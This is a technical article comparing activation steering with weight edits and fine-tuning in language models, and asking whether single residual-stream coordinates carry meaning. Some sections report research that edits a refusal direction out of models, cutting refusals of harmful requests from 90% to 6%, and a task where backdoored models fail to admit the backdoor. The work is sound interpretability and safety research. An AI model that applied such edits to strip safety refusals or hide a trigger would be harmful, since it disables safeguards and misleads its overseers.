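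The negative factor contradicts the paper's statement that the update preserves the activation's sign. The update preserves the sign only when γ_i is greater than −1. When α is 8 or more, any negative γ_i is at most −4, so the update reverses the coordinate's sign and at least triples its magnitude.

The reversal also makes AUSteer depend on an arbitrary feature of the weights. If we multiply row i of W_V and column i of the head's part of W_O by −1, the two signs cancel and the model's outputs stay the same. But this flips the sign of coordinate i of the head output, so a coordinate that was higher in the good examples is now lower in them, and AUSteer would multiply it by −12.5 instead of 14.5. Steering would therefore make two models with identical outputs give different answers.

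This equivalence assumes that the intervention applies to every token. Many steering methods are more selective. Panickssery and colleagues, for instance, added their vector only after the user's prompt. A permanent edit also changes how the model processes the prompt, including the keys and values that later tokens attend to. To reproduce selective steering, we would have to run the prompt through the original weights and then switch to the edited ones. Feng and colleagues identify the steered vectors in their captions but don't specify which tokens AUSteer changes. Anyone converting a steered model into an edited one should therefore check the released code for the token positions and the exact place where it modifies the activation, especially in Gemma 2.

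### Adding a constant or using a gate

Adding a constant c to x_i has a different counterpart. The output becomes

W(x + c e_i) = Wx + c W_:,i,

where e_i has a 1 in place i and zeros elsewhere. The extra term c W_:,i doesn't depend on x, so it is a bias, a fixed vector that a layer adds after multiplying by its matrix. No edit to W itself can reproduce it. If x is all zeros, every matrix gives zero, whereas the steered output is c W_:,i. The linear layers of LLaMA2 have no biases, so a permanent version of additive steering would need a new parameter.

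*Why Steering Works* (2026) uses the same argument for whole steering vectors and treats activation steering as a special case of a parameter update. The argument also applies to the residual stream, where adding αv after layer 20 at every token is the same as giving that layer's W_down a bias of αv. A weight edit can therefore exactly reproduce adding a constant to the stream, though not multiplying one of its coordinates.

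We can combine the two operations to fix a coordinate at a chosen value. Geva and colleagues did this in GPT-2 by setting the coefficients of ten value vectors to 3. Doing this at every token has the same effect as setting each of the ten neurons' columns of W_down to zero and adding three times the original column as a bias.

*Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* notes that amplification cannot induce an absent feature, since it only scales what is already there. For a single coordinate, AUSteer's multiplication therefore has no effect on a token where x_i is zero and very little where it is close to zero. Adding a constant, by contrast, has the same direct effect on the output whatever x_i was.

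A gate, which changes the strength of the intervention according to the input, generally has no fixed weight equivalent. Suppose that x_i becomes s(x) x_i, where the factor s(x) depends on the activation. A fixed matrix W′ would have to satisfy

W′x = Wx + (s(x) − 1) x_i W_:,i

for every x. The left side is linear in x, and the right side usually isn't. In the small example above, let the factor on the second coordinate be 1.5 when the first coordinate is positive and 1 otherwise. The inputs (1, 2) and (−1, 2) then give (−1, 9) and (−4, 6). Any fixed matrix with those outputs must map the sum of the inputs, (0, 4), to the sum of the outputs, (−5, 15). But the gated version gives (−4, 12), because the first coordinate of (0, 4) isn't positive.

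PSR, a current gated method described by Yang and colleagues, learns a steering direction together with a gate that depends on the activation, so the steering strength varies from token to token. The gate makes the method more flexible, but no fixed change to the existing matrices or biases can reproduce its effect.

The correspondence also doesn't extend to weight changes in general. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) argues that matching weight updates, such as those from fine-tuning, with activation changes requires modifying activations throughout the model. Rescaling a single column or row is unusually easy to match because its whole effect passes through one coordinate.

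### How normalisation mixes the coordinates

Steering a coordinate changes only its own column's contribution to the output of W. This independence ends at the next RMSNorm. If we double only the second coordinate of (3, 4), with the gains set to 1 as before, the normalised vector changes from (0.849, 1.131) to (0.497, 1.324). The first normalised coordinate falls by 41%, and the second rises by only 17%.

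The general size of this effect is easy to calculate. Let p be the share of the vector's squared length that comes from coordinate i:

p = h_i² / (h_1² + … + h_d²).

Multiplying h_i by s multiplies RMS(h) by √(1 + (s² − 1)p), so every other coordinate is smaller by that factor after normalisation. In the example, p is 16/25 and the factor is about 1.71.

How much an edit shrinks the other coordinates depends heavily on the edited coordinate's initial size. An average coordinate in a stream of 4,096 has p = 1/4,096. Doubling it shrinks the others by less than 0.04%, and multiplying it by 14.5 shrinks them by about 2.5%. But if the coordinate accounts for a tenth of the squared length, multiplying it by 14.5 shrinks the others by 79%.

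For AUSteer's MLP variant, s in this formula is the change in the stream coordinate, which generally differs from the factor applied to the MLP output because other blocks have written to the same coordinate. The head variant changes more of the stream. Column i of W_O usually has nonzero entries in all 4,096 places, so steering one coordinate of a head output changes every coordinate of the stream, even before normalisation. AUSteer counts the "at most 100" activations it steers at the point of intervention, and the count would be much higher after multiplication by W_O.

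Normalisation also offers a simpler explanation for one of AUSteer's experiments. Feng and colleagues wanted to show that different units control different token distributions, so they scaled individual coordinates of a head output in layer 27 by factors from 10 to 100,000. They compared the output distribution at each factor with the one at 100,000, using KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The divergence fell as the factor rose, so the outputs converged. The outputs for coordinates 44 and 84 moved further apart from each other.

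We should expect this of any column. As s grows, s x_i W_:,i dominates the stream, and RMSNorm removes its length. Only the column's direction and the sign of x_i are left, so raising s further changes almost nothing. Later blocks cannot prevent this, because their inputs are normalised and so their outputs stay bounded while the steered term keeps growing. Adding larger and larger multiples of a random vector would also make the output converge, and two random vectors with different directions would generally lead to different limits. The experiment confirms that the two columns affect the logits differently when they overwhelm everything else. It doesn't show that either has a stable effect at ordinary strengths, or that the model uses them as separate units.

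### What an exact edit does not guarantee

The equality gives the exact change in a block's output, which is (s − 1) x_i W_:,i for a column edit. Any later layer may amplify that change or compensate for it, so the equality doesn't determine how the model's answer changes. Feng and colleagues find that steering some coordinates of a single head improves accuracy, while steering others reduces it. The algebra is identical in both cases, so we have to run the model to find out which effect a coordinate has.

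We also can't predict the effect of editing a group of coordinates from the effects of editing each one alone. If we scale two coordinates of a head output, the changes in the block's output add up exactly, but the changes in the final logits generally don't, because each edit alters the normalisation and neuron activations that the other edit's effect depends on. This matters for AUSteer, which scores each coordinate separately and then steers up to 100 together.

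The equality is also not evidence that a coordinate means anything, because both it and the column formula hold equally well for randomly rotated axes. A meaningful coordinate would have to respond more to something recognisable in the text, or affect the output more consistently, than a random direction does.

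## How activation edits compare with weight edits and fine-tuning

Researchers use "equivalent" in three senses when they compare changes to activations with changes to weights. In the strictest sense, the two changes give the same output for every input. In a weaker sense, they agree to first order, so their outputs are nearly the same when the changes are small. In the weakest sense, the two resulting models get similar scores on a test set, which can happen even if they work quite differently inside.

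The row and column weight edits for single coordinates exactly match the corresponding activation edits, and so does the weight edit that removes an arbitrary direction from the residual stream. Fine-tuning is harder to match with activation edits because it changes many matrices at once. The evidence that steering can replace it comes from either first-order approximations or test scores.

### Removing a direction from the stream

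Let d be a unit vector, such as a steering vector rescaled to length 1. The part of h that lies along d is d(dᵀh), so removing it gives

h − d(dᵀh) = (I − ddᵀ)h,

where I is the identity matrix. If W_out is a matrix that writes to the stream and z is its input, it contributes W_out z. Removing d from that contribution gives

(I − ddᵀ)(W_out z) = ((I − ddᵀ)W_out) z.

We can therefore replace W_out with (I − ddᵀ)W_out and get the same result for every z without intervening at run time. For example, the matrix with rows (2, −1) and (0, 3) maps (1, 2) to (0, 6). If d = (0.6, 0.8), the edited matrix has rows (1.28, −2.08) and (−0.96, 1.56) and maps (1, 2) to (−2.88, 2.16), which is (0, 6) minus 4.8d and is perpendicular to d.

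Unless d is a coordinate axis, the edit usually changes every entry of the matrix. It subtracts some multiple of d from each column, so the change has rank 1, meaning we can write it as a column vector times a row vector.

Editing W_out removes d only from that matrix's output. To keep d out of the residual stream throughout LLaMA2-7B, we have to edit all 65 matrices that write to it.

*Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* also gives a partial weight edit, W_out ± a·ddᵀW_out, which weakens or strengthens the direction d by a fraction a. This corresponds to scaling what each block adds to the residual stream, not to scaling the stream itself after every layer. If the component along d is halved in everything written to the stream, the stream has half as much of it. But halving the stream's own component after every layer of a 32-layer model halves the embedding's share 32 times. Full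 removal works in either place because removing d twice is the same as removing it once.

The weight edit is not exact in Gemma 2 because of the extra RMSNorm after each block. Removing d from W_down shortens the block's output, so the normalisation enlarges what is left, and the learned gains can then bring back a component along d.

### Fine-tuning after the edit

An exact edit stays exact only while the weights stay fixed. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* measures how well such edits survive further training. The researchers found a direction associated with refusing harmful requests and edited it out of five instruction-tuned models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, completely in three Llama models and partially in the other two. The average refusal rate on 100 harmful requests fell from 90% to 6%. They then fine-tuned the edited models on 262,144 general instruction examples,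 an estimated 0.1% of which were refusals. The refusal rate rose to 61%, and the edit lost 69% of its effect on average. In unedited models, the same training raised the refusal rate only from 90% to 94%.

Training had not undone the edit, though that would be the obvious explanation. Across 20 runs, which also included a second behaviour (brevity) and reinforcement learning, the fine-tuning update cancelled at most 0.79% of the edit, and 0.09% on average.

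On average, training changed the weights 2.9 times as much along d as along a random direction. But the new weights along d were almost perpendicular to the pattern that the edit had removed, with an average cosine of 0.071 in the runs with full removal. The matrices had begun to write along d again, but only weakly and in response to different inputs.

How refusal came back is unknown. The measurements cover W_O and W_down but not the embedding or the matrices that read from the residual stream, and training may have changed those to produce refusals from other directions. The researchers also didn't remove d a second time to see whether refusal still depended on it. After reinforcement learning, the refusal rate was only 7%, but that training used different data with a much sparser signal against the edit, so the comparison doesn't show that reinforcement learning itself is less likely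 to restore refusal.

Projecting out a direction d at run time and editing the weight matrices to remove it are mathematically equivalent, but their effects can differ after fine-tuning. The projection would still remove everything along d, whereas fine-tuning can change an edited matrix so that it writes along d again. Inspecting the weights is also not enough to tell whether an edit still works.

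### The first-order match with fine-tuning

*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* compares steering with fine-tuning inside a gated MLP. Let g = W_gate h and u = W_up h, where h is the MLP's input, so that the neurons are m = φ(g) ⊙ u and the output is W_down m. If we steer the input from h to h + Δh, the output changes by approximately

W_down [φ′(g) ⊙ u ⊙ (W_gate Δh) + φ(g) ⊙ (W_up Δh)].

The first term in the brackets comes from the gate, whose slope is φ′, and the second from the values that the gate lets through. If we leave h alone and change the three matrices instead, the output changes by approximately

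(ΔW_down) m + W_down [φ′(g) ⊙ u ⊙ (ΔW_gate h) + φ(g) ⊙ (ΔW_up h)].

Both formulas omit terms that involve squares and products of the changes, so they are less accurate for larger changes. For example, a one-neuron MLP with SiLU and all three weights equal to 1 outputs 0.731 for an input of 1. Raising the input by 0.1 raises the output by 0.177, and the formula predicts 0.166. Raising it by 1 raises the output by 2.79, but the formula predicts only 1.66. The row and column edits are exact for any factor, whether 1.01 or 14.5.

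The bracketed parts of the two formulas have the same form but not necessarily the same value. They agree term by term only if a single Δh satisfies both W_gate Δh = ΔW_gate h and W_up Δh = ΔW_up h. In LLaMA2-7B, these conditions give 22,016 equations in 4,096 unknowns.

The term (ΔW_down)m has no counterpart in the steering formula, and the paper concludes that steering before the MLP can't supply it. This is right for a term-by-term comparison, but if we could pick a different Δh for every token, we could imitate any small change in the output, provided the 4,096 × 4,096 matrix describing the MLP's first-order response is invertible. However, the necessary Δh might be too large for the first-order approximation to hold, and a practical method has to use one rule for all tokens. Steering the MLP output is simpler, because a change made there can include (ΔW_down)m directly.

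### Steering after the skip connection

The paper also recommends steering after the skip connection, which adds the stream entering a block to the block's output. A fixed steering vector has the same effect before or after this addition, because it becomes part of the same sum. The position matters for adapters, small trained functions that calculate the change from the activation they receive, because an adapter on the MLP output can't respond to anything else in the stream. In a Llama 3.2 model, the length of the MLP output was only 40% to 70% of the length of the full layer's output, depending on the layer.

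Proposition 4.1 of the paper describes what each kind of change can't express. Let x be the stream before the MLP adds to it, and F(x) the neurons. A layer with both kinds of change computes

(I + S)(x + (W_down + δW)F(x)),

where S is a linear steering adapter after the skip connection and δW is a change to W_down. Fine-tuning alone sets S to zero, so x always passes through unchanged. Steering alone sets δW to zero, and the same matrix I + S then multiplies both x and the MLP output. Neither can produce an arbitrary combination Ax + BF(x).

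Steering and fine-tuning together can almost always produce a target of the form Ax + BF(x). Setting I + S = A and W_down + δW = A⁻¹B works whenever A is invertible. (The published proof has (A − I)⁻¹ in place of A⁻¹, which doesn't give the required result.) For example, suppose all the quantities are single numbers, W_down is 1, and the target is 2x + 6F(x). Fine-tuning alone gives x + cF(x) for some c, and steering alone gives cx + cF(x), so neither can match the target. Using both, with S = 1 and δW = 2, gives 2(x + 3F(x)), which equals the target.

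The proposition also explains why no edit to W_down is equivalent to multiplying a coordinate in the middle of the stream, because the multiplication changes x, which δW can't change. But the proposition covers only one layer with fixed neurons. Full fine-tuning can also change W_gate, W_up and the earlier layers that produce x, so the proposition doesn't show that a fully fine-tuned model is less capable than a steered one.

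### Trained steering and fine-tuning on test sets

Much fine-tuning uses LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes a matrix W and trains a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices. *Why Steering Works* puts fine-tuning, LoRA and steering vectors into one formula:

(W + m₁ΔW)h + (b + m₂Δb),

where b is a bias and m₁ and m₂ set the strength. The common formula doesn't make them interchangeable. A steering vector changes only the bias, while LoRA's shift, BAh, depends on the input.

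The adapters in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* resemble LoRA in this respect. After every layer they add W₂W₁h to the stream, where W₁ reduces the stream to 8 numbers and W₂ expands them again. The researchers trained the adapters on six tasks: reading comprehension (BoolQ), commonsense reasoning (Winogrande), science questions (ARC-Challenge), two sets of maths problems (GSM8K and AQuA) and long nested list operations (ListOps). The main result is an average accuracy within 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points of full fine-tuning, with 0.04% of the parameters trained. The table gives the average gap for the three models trained at that percentage. The vector version trained about 0.003% of the parameters, and the LoRA version trained 0.41% to 0.45%.

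| Model | Adapter after every layer | One fixed vector per layer | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.2 | −2.6 | −2.2 |
| Gemma-3-1B | −0.7 | −4.7 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | −0.9 | −3.4 | +0.8 |

Some gaps on individual tasks are larger than the average gaps. On ListOps, Qwen3-4B scored 3.1 points lower with the adapter than with full fine-tuning, and 11.8 points lower with fixed vectors. LoRA was also better than the adapter on this model, though it trained about ten times as many parameters.

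These results are good evidence for trained steering but provide little evidence about single coordinates. The researchers fitted the adapters to each task by gradient descent. The 0.04% is the share of parameters trained, and the adapters can still change every coordinate of the stream after every layer.

Even fixed vectors do well in some settings. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025), vectors trained by reinforcement learning came close to full fine-tuning on maths benchmarks for nearly all combinations of model and dataset. LoRA closed the remaining gap in most cases.

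In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) looked inside the fine-tuned model to see why a vector might be enough. They trained LoRA on the MLPs of Gemma 3 12B with tasks that test whether a model generalises from scattered hints. In one task, the model learns to make risky choices and then has to recognise that it is risk-seeking. When they trained LoRA on a single layer, it in effect learned one direction: the vectors it added at 40 token positions were almost parallel, even though half of the tokens came from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Steering vectors trained from scratch matched or beat LoRA on the test sets, except on a backdoor task, where the model should behave riskily only after a trigger.

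Interventions with similar scores could still differ from each other. Wang and colleagues trained the steering vector for one of the functions the model had to learn five times with different random seeds, and the resulting vectors had low cosine similarity with each other. Results on the backdoor task depended heavily on the test. The models trained with LoRA and with the steering vector were almost perfect on new examples of the trained behaviour, but both did worse than the original model when asked whether they had a backdoor.

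### Steer2Edit: using a steering vector to choose weight edits

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, use steering vectors to decide which weights to change and by how much. Their method needs no gradient training. It treats each head's part of W_O, and each neuron's column of W_down, as a separate component W. For every block it computes a steering vector v, the difference between the block's average output on responses with and without the wanted behaviour. Each component then receives the update

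ΔW = λ v̂k̂ᵀ, with v̂ = v/‖v‖ and k̂ = Wᵀv/‖Wᵀv‖.

For an input x, the edited component adds λ(k̂ · x)v̂ to its old output. The change is always along v̂, but its size depends on x. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* describes a rank-1 LoRA in the same way, as a steering vector with an input-dependent weight.

 The remark in *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) concerns image generators, but the algebra is the same for language models.

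The choice of k̂ makes the added amount rise and fall with what the component already writes along v. Substituting it into the update gives

ΔW = (λ/‖Wᵀv̂‖) v̂v̂ᵀW,

which is the partial directional edit from above, with a separate strength for each component. For a neuron, W is a single column and k̂ is either 1 or −1, so the edit adds a multiple of v̂ to that column. This generally changes the column's direction, whereas scaling the neuron would change only its length or sign.

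The strength λ depends on c, the cosine between v and the component's average output:

λ = sign(c) · max(|c| − ρα, 0) / (ρ(1 − α)).

ρ limits the total size of the edits, and α controls how many components stay unchanged. With ρ = 0.2 and α = 0.8, a component with c = 0.1 falls below the threshold of 0.16 and gets no edit, while one with c = 0.2 gets λ = 1. Heads that usually write along v become stronger in that direction, and those that usually write against it become weaker.

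The edited weights change each component's activation by exactly λ(k̂ · x)v̂, which depends on the input x, whereas ordinary steering adds the same αv for every input. Steer2Edit is therefore a different intervention that starts from the same vector, and its value depends on the test results.

Sun and colleagues tested it on resistance to jailbreaks, truthfulness and reasoning length, using two models for each. They report that, at matched performance on unrelated tasks, it beat the best of three steering baselines by 17.2% in safety, 9.8% in truthfulness and 12.2% in length reduction. In LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, accuracy on the TruthfulQA benchmark rose from 40.3% to 53.1%, while average accuracy on three unrelated benchmarks fell from 65.8% to 62.7%. The drop was much larger in LLaMA-2-70B-Chat, where the refusal rate under jailbreak attacks rose from 66.6% to 97.0% but accuracy on the unrelated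 benchmarks fell from 51.8% to 35.7%.

The edits for safety and truthfulness were mostly in a few attention heads, while those for shorter reasoning were spread over many MLP neurons. Editing only a few components mattered for safety, since editing all of them in LLaMA-2-7B-Chat reduced refusals to almost zero and removed most of the model's accuracy on other tasks. But sparsity alone was not sufficient, since the refusal rate was 41% when a simple cut-off replaced the formula for λ and the number of components stayed the same, compared with 88% for the full method.

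They also compared Steer2Edit with AUSteer on LLaMA-2-7B-Chat:

| Method | Refusal under jailbreak attacks | Accuracy on unrelated tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 49.9% | 35.5% |
| AUSteer, 100 feed-forward units | 77.2% | 30.2% |
| AUSteer, 2,000 attention units | 87.5% | 16.0% |
| Steer2Edit | 88.2% | 28.0% |

Steer2Edit is clearly better than the attention version of AUSteer here. It scores 11 points higher on safety than the version with 100 units, and about 2 points lower on accuracy. The comparison is not quite fair to AUSteer, because Sun and colleagues multiplied every selected unit by the same factor, 1 + α, whereas the original method gives each coordinate its own factor, which can be negative. The two methods also selected different components, so we can't tell how much of the benefit comes from editing along v and how much from choosing better places to edit.

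## Whether single coordinates of the residual stream and attention heads carry meaning

In most current transformers, the architecture gives no special status to any coordinate of the residual stream or of a head output. Training changes this for the stream, where a few coordinates take extreme values and a single coordinate matches recognisable properties of text, on average, only slightly better than a random direction does. This comparison didn't include head outputs. Anyone who proposes steering single coordinates therefore has to show that the original axes contribute to the result.

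### Rotating the residual stream

We can rotate the residual stream by a matrix R without changing the model's answers if we replace every matrix W that writes to the stream with RW and every matrix W that reads from it with WRᵀ. Rotation preserves the stream vector's length, so RMSNorm still divides by the same number. As *ARO* (2026) points out, the embeddings, all the layers and the unembedding matrix must share the same R because they all read from or write to the same running sum.

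Stretching the axes would not work. If we doubled one coordinate everywhere and halved the matching column of every matrix that reads it, RMS(h) would change by a factor that depends on the prompt, and no fixed matrix could undo that change.

We have to multiply the gains into the readers before rotating, because the gains scale each coordinate separately and so depend on the axes. Suppose the normalised vector is (1, 1) and the gains are 1 and 3, so the readers receive (1, 3). If we rotate the vector by 45 degrees to (1.41, 0), apply the gains there and rotate back, the readers receive (1, 1), and the gain of 3 has no effect. Once we multiply column i of each reader by its gain g_i, we can set all the gains to 1, and the rotation is exact.

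LayerNorm, which GPT-2 uses, allows fewer rotations. It subtracts the mean, which removes the component along the vector (1, 1, …, 1), so *Transformer models are gauge invariant* (2024) restricts the symmetry to rotations that leave that direction in place. Rewriting the model recovers the other rotations. Subtracting the mean is the same as multiplying by the matrix I − (1/d)11ᵀ, where 1 is a vector of d ones, so *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) merges the subtraction into the neighbouring matrices, which turns LayerNorm into RMSNorm.

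Gemma 2 breaks the rotational symmetry because it applies an extra RMSNorm to each block's output, which multiplies every coordinate by its own gain, before adding the result to the stream. We can't move these gains back into W_O or W_down, because the normalisation comes in between. With gains of 1 and 3, block outputs of (1, 0) and (0, 1) add vectors to the stream whose lengths differ by a factor of 3. If we build the gains into the matrix instead, the outputs become (1, 0) and (0, 3), and the normalisation makes them equally long. Unless some of the gains are equal, we can only reorder the coordinates and flip their signs without changing what the model computes. *QuaRot* (2024) accordingly assumes a model that normalises before each block. Gemma 2's axes are therefore special by design, but only because each coordinate has its own gain, which doesn't give any coordinate a meaning.

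Engineers already use the rotation symmetry for quantisation, which stores weights and activations with fewer bits. A few coordinates with extreme values widen the range those bits have to cover, and a rotation spreads these values across many coordinates. *DartQuant* (2025) builds one rotation into all the stream's readers and writers, and another into W_V, which rotates the head outputs. Coordinate 1,300 of the rotated model is then a mixture of the original coordinates, so a list of coordinates selected for steering in the original model will not work in the rotated one unless the user also applies the rotation.

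### The freedom inside a head

Head outputs have even more freedom. Take any invertible 128 × 128 matrix M, replace the head's W_V with MW_V, and replace its part of W_O with W_O M⁻¹. With attention weights a_j, the head now adds

W_O M⁻¹ Σ_j a_j M W_V x_j = W_O Σ_j a_j W_V x_j,

which is what it added before. M can stretch and skew the axes as well as rotate them, because nothing between W_V and W_O depends on the length of the head output. The edits in the earlier sections that doubled a row and halved a column, or flipped the signs of both, are special cases in which M is diagonal.

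Suppose a head with two coordinates outputs (3, 1), and c₁ and c₂ are the columns of its part of W_O. The head then adds 3c₁ + c₂ to the residual stream. Changing the head's basis with the matrix M, whose rows are (1, 1) and (0, 1), turns the output into (4, 1) and the columns into c₁ and c₂ − c₁. The head still adds 4c₁ + (c₂ − c₁) = 3c₁ + c₂, so the two models give identical answers when neither is steered. But steering by doubling the second coordinate adds an extra c₂ − c₁ to the stream in the new model and an extra c₂ in the original.

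*On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) concludes that the attention output determines only the product of W_V and W_O, so a head's individual value directions are not identifiable. This also holds for LLaMA2, which uses rotary position encoding. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) notes that this encoding restricts which rotations of the queries and keys are possible but doesn't affect the symmetry between W_V and W_O.

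Each of the 1,024 heads in LLaMA2-7B can have its own matrix M, but every layer must use the same rotation of the residual stream. In models with grouped-query attention, heads that share a W_V must also share M. *Neural Compression over Equivalence Classes* (2026) gives the corresponding change to each head's output matrix.

MLP outputs are added directly to the residual stream, so they share its axes. Unlike the axes of an attention head, these can't be changed independently of the stream's. Evidence about the stream is therefore also relevant to AUSteer's MLP variant, but the head variant needs separate evidence.

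### Evidence that training favours the original axes

The symmetry argument shows that many versions of a model compute the same function, but training might still produce some of them more often than others. Researchers at Anthropic investigated this after Tim Dettmers reported that certain stream coordinates in large transformers reach values up to 20 times larger than any other coordinate. If the model stored its features in random directions, a large feature would be spread over the whole stream. In a stream of d coordinates, each would typically hold 1/√d of the feature's magnitude, or about 3% when d is 1,280.

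They found the same extreme values in a model with 200 million parameters and a stream of that width. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates exceeded 6 in absolute value at some point in the test text. Because any such threshold is arbitrary, they also measured kurtosis. For the coordinates h_i of one token's activation, with mean μ, it is

kurtosis = mean of (h_i − μ)⁴ / (mean of (h_i − μ)²)².

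The coordinates of a random direction in a high-dimensional space are distributed almost normally, and so are those of a sum of such directions. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3, so a residual stream without special axes should have a kurtosis of about 3. A vector of 1,280 numbers with a single nonzero entry has a kurtosis of almost 1,280. The model's activations had a kurtosis far above 3, but a random rotation brought it down to almost exactly 3.

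A high kurtosis shows that the axes differ from random ones, but not that any coordinate has a meaning. A kurtosis of 3 wouldn't prove that the axes are arbitrary, since normally distributed features could produce it too.

To find the cause, the researchers then replaced LayerNorm with a version that doesn't subtract the mean and has one gain for all coordinates. The model performed equally well, and the extreme values remained. Another candidate was rounding error. Computers lose precision when they add numbers of very different sizes, and a model might lose less if its large features had their own coordinates. But rotating the trained model with a random matrix increased its loss by only a tiny amount compared with the differences between training runs.

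They also trained two models with built-in rotations. In one model, the same fixed rotation separated the stream from every block, so the stream and the weight matrices used different axes. The stream's kurtosis was about 3, but extreme values reappeared when the activations were rotated back to the axes of the weight matrices. In the other model, every connection between a block and the stream had its own rotation, and only weak traces of the effect appeared. Both models performed as well as the ordinary one. Special axes seem to emerge when all the layers store their weights in the same basis, but a transformer doesn't need them to work well.

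### Adam and other causes

That left Adam, the standard optimiser for training transformers, as the most likely cause. Adam keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. This gives all weights updates of a similar size, but it also makes the update depend on the choice of axes. If the gradient for two weights is (3, 1), plain gradient descent moves them in proportion to (3, 1), while Adam's first step moves both by about the same amount. If we rotate the axes so that the first one points along the gradient, Adam's first step is parallel to the gradient. The researchers at Anthropic described their evidence that Adam was the cause as suggestive but not conclusive.

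Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested it directly in *From Attention to Activation* by training 130-million-parameter versions of GPT-2 with different optimisers. One was SGD (stochastic gradient descent), which treats all directions alike. They also built OrthoAdam, which rotates each gradient with a fixed random matrix, computes Adam's update in the new basis and rotates the result back. In the table, "modified softmax" means that they added 1 to the softmax's denominator so that a head can give all tokens low attention.

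| Optimiser | Normalisation gains | Softmax | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | one shared | modified | 140.0 | 26.6 |
| SGD with momentum | one shared | modified | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum | one shared | modified | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | one shared | modified | 3.0 | 26.8 |
| OrthoAdam | one per coordinate | modified | 380.9 | 26.7 |
| OrthoAdam | one shared | ordinary | 323.0 | 27.3 |

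The first four rows are strong evidence that Adam's dependence on the axes contributes to the extreme values. OrthoAdam removed the outliers with almost no increase in perplexity. The SGD models trained eight times as long, so their perplexities aren't comparable with the others. In a larger model, with 1.4 billion parameters, OrthoAdam and the modified softmax together reduced the kurtosis for tokens after the first from 352 to 3.0, and perplexity stayed at about 13.

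The last two rows show that OrthoAdam didn't prevent the outliers when each coordinate had a separate gain, as in LLaMA2. In the earlier experiment at Anthropic, outliers remained without the separate gains, but that model still used Adam, so the two results are compatible. Either Adam or separate gains seems to be enough to produce outliers. After training, we can fold the gains into the layers that read from the residual stream without changing the model's outputs, but during training the gains are parameters tied to individual coordinates.

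The effect of the ordinary softmax is harder to explain, because softmax acts across token positions and doesn't depend on the stream's axes. In GPT-2, the remaining outliers were mostly at the first token, which many heads attend to when attending to other tokens wouldn't be useful. In a small model with LLaMA2's architecture, later tokens also had large outliers. Their kurtosis was about 170 with OrthoAdam alone and fell to 6.9 only when the modified softmax was added. Adam is therefore a cause of special axes, but the experiments don't show that it is the only one.

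### Outlier coordinates and frequent tokens

Kaul and colleagues suspected that the extreme coordinates are a by-product of the optimiser and correspond to nothing in the text, because the same ones stand out for every input. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) found that at least some have a function. They studied the last layer of eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 50,000 passages from Wikipedia. They called a coordinate an outlier if its median absolute value was among the top 1% of all values in the layer. Each model had between 4 and 38 outliers.

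Setting the outliers to zero often damaged the model badly. In Llama 3 8B, zeroing 12 of 4,096 coordinates reduced next-token accuracy from 49.2% to 41.8%. In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, zeroing 38 reduced it from 49.9% to 32.2%. Zeroing the same number of random coordinates never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points.

That comparison exaggerates the importance of these axes, because the outliers were on average at least eight standard deviations above the mean, so deleting them removes much more of the activation than deleting ordinary coordinates does. A fairer control would remove an equally large component along random directions. The evidence about what the outliers do is stronger. With every coordinate except the outliers set to zero, Pythia-12B predicted "the" for 15,272 of the 50,000 passages. In the full model, the 36 outliers contributed about as much to the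 logits of the tokens they favour as the other 5,084 coordinates combined.

The outliers' contribution barely depends on the context. When Pythia-12B correctly preferred "States" to "the", the outliers still favoured "the", but the other coordinates outweighed them. The outliers work like a constant bias towards common words, which is a sensible default because "the" and "a" alone made up 7.5% of the correct answers. They took on this role after about 3,000 to 4,000 training steps, by which time the model had already learned to predict common words without them.

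Five of the eight models showed this pattern. In Gemma 2 9B and OPT-13B, removing the outliers hardly affected accuracy. In Stable LM 2 12B, it reduced accuracy a lot, but the outliers didn't clearly favour frequent tokens.

These are the clearest examples of residual stream coordinates with a function of their own, but they are a poor model for coordinate steering in general. There are few of them, they sit right before the unembedding matrix, and they encode a default rather than a concept such as honesty or refusal. Most were not outliers in earlier layers, so a coordinate's role can also change with depth.

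### Comparing ordinary coordinates with rotated ones

We can't infer from the outliers whether the thousands of ordinary coordinates are special too. It is easy to find patterns in them that would appear along any axis. In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) recorded the stream of Llama 3.1 8B before every attention and MLP block and correlated each coordinate with itself one block later. They found that most correlations were above 0.8 even in the early layers, which they considered surprising for a stream without a privileged basis.

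But each block adds to the residual stream, so the values along any direction should be correlated from one block to the next. If the addition is unrelated to the old value and has half its standard deviation, the correlation is 1/√1.25, or 0.89, along any axis. The controls shuffled the order of the layers but did not rotate the axes, so the result doesn't show whether the original coordinates are special.

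De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, made the missing comparison in 12 models from six families, with between 124 million and 3 billion parameters: four sizes of GPT-2, two of Llama 3.2, three of Mamba, and one each of Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Pythia. Unlike the others, Mamba doesn't use attention.

Their test compares the responses of a model's stream coordinates to a set of sentences with the responses of some target, such as another model's coordinates, to the same sentences. For each target coordinate, they find the single stream coordinate with the highest absolute correlation on one part of the data. They then measure the pair's correlation on held-out sentences and average over all target coordinates. Finally, they rotate the stream at random and repeat the whole procedure, including the search for the best match.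 Rotation preserves every distance between sentences, so if the original axes were arbitrary, the score would stay the same.

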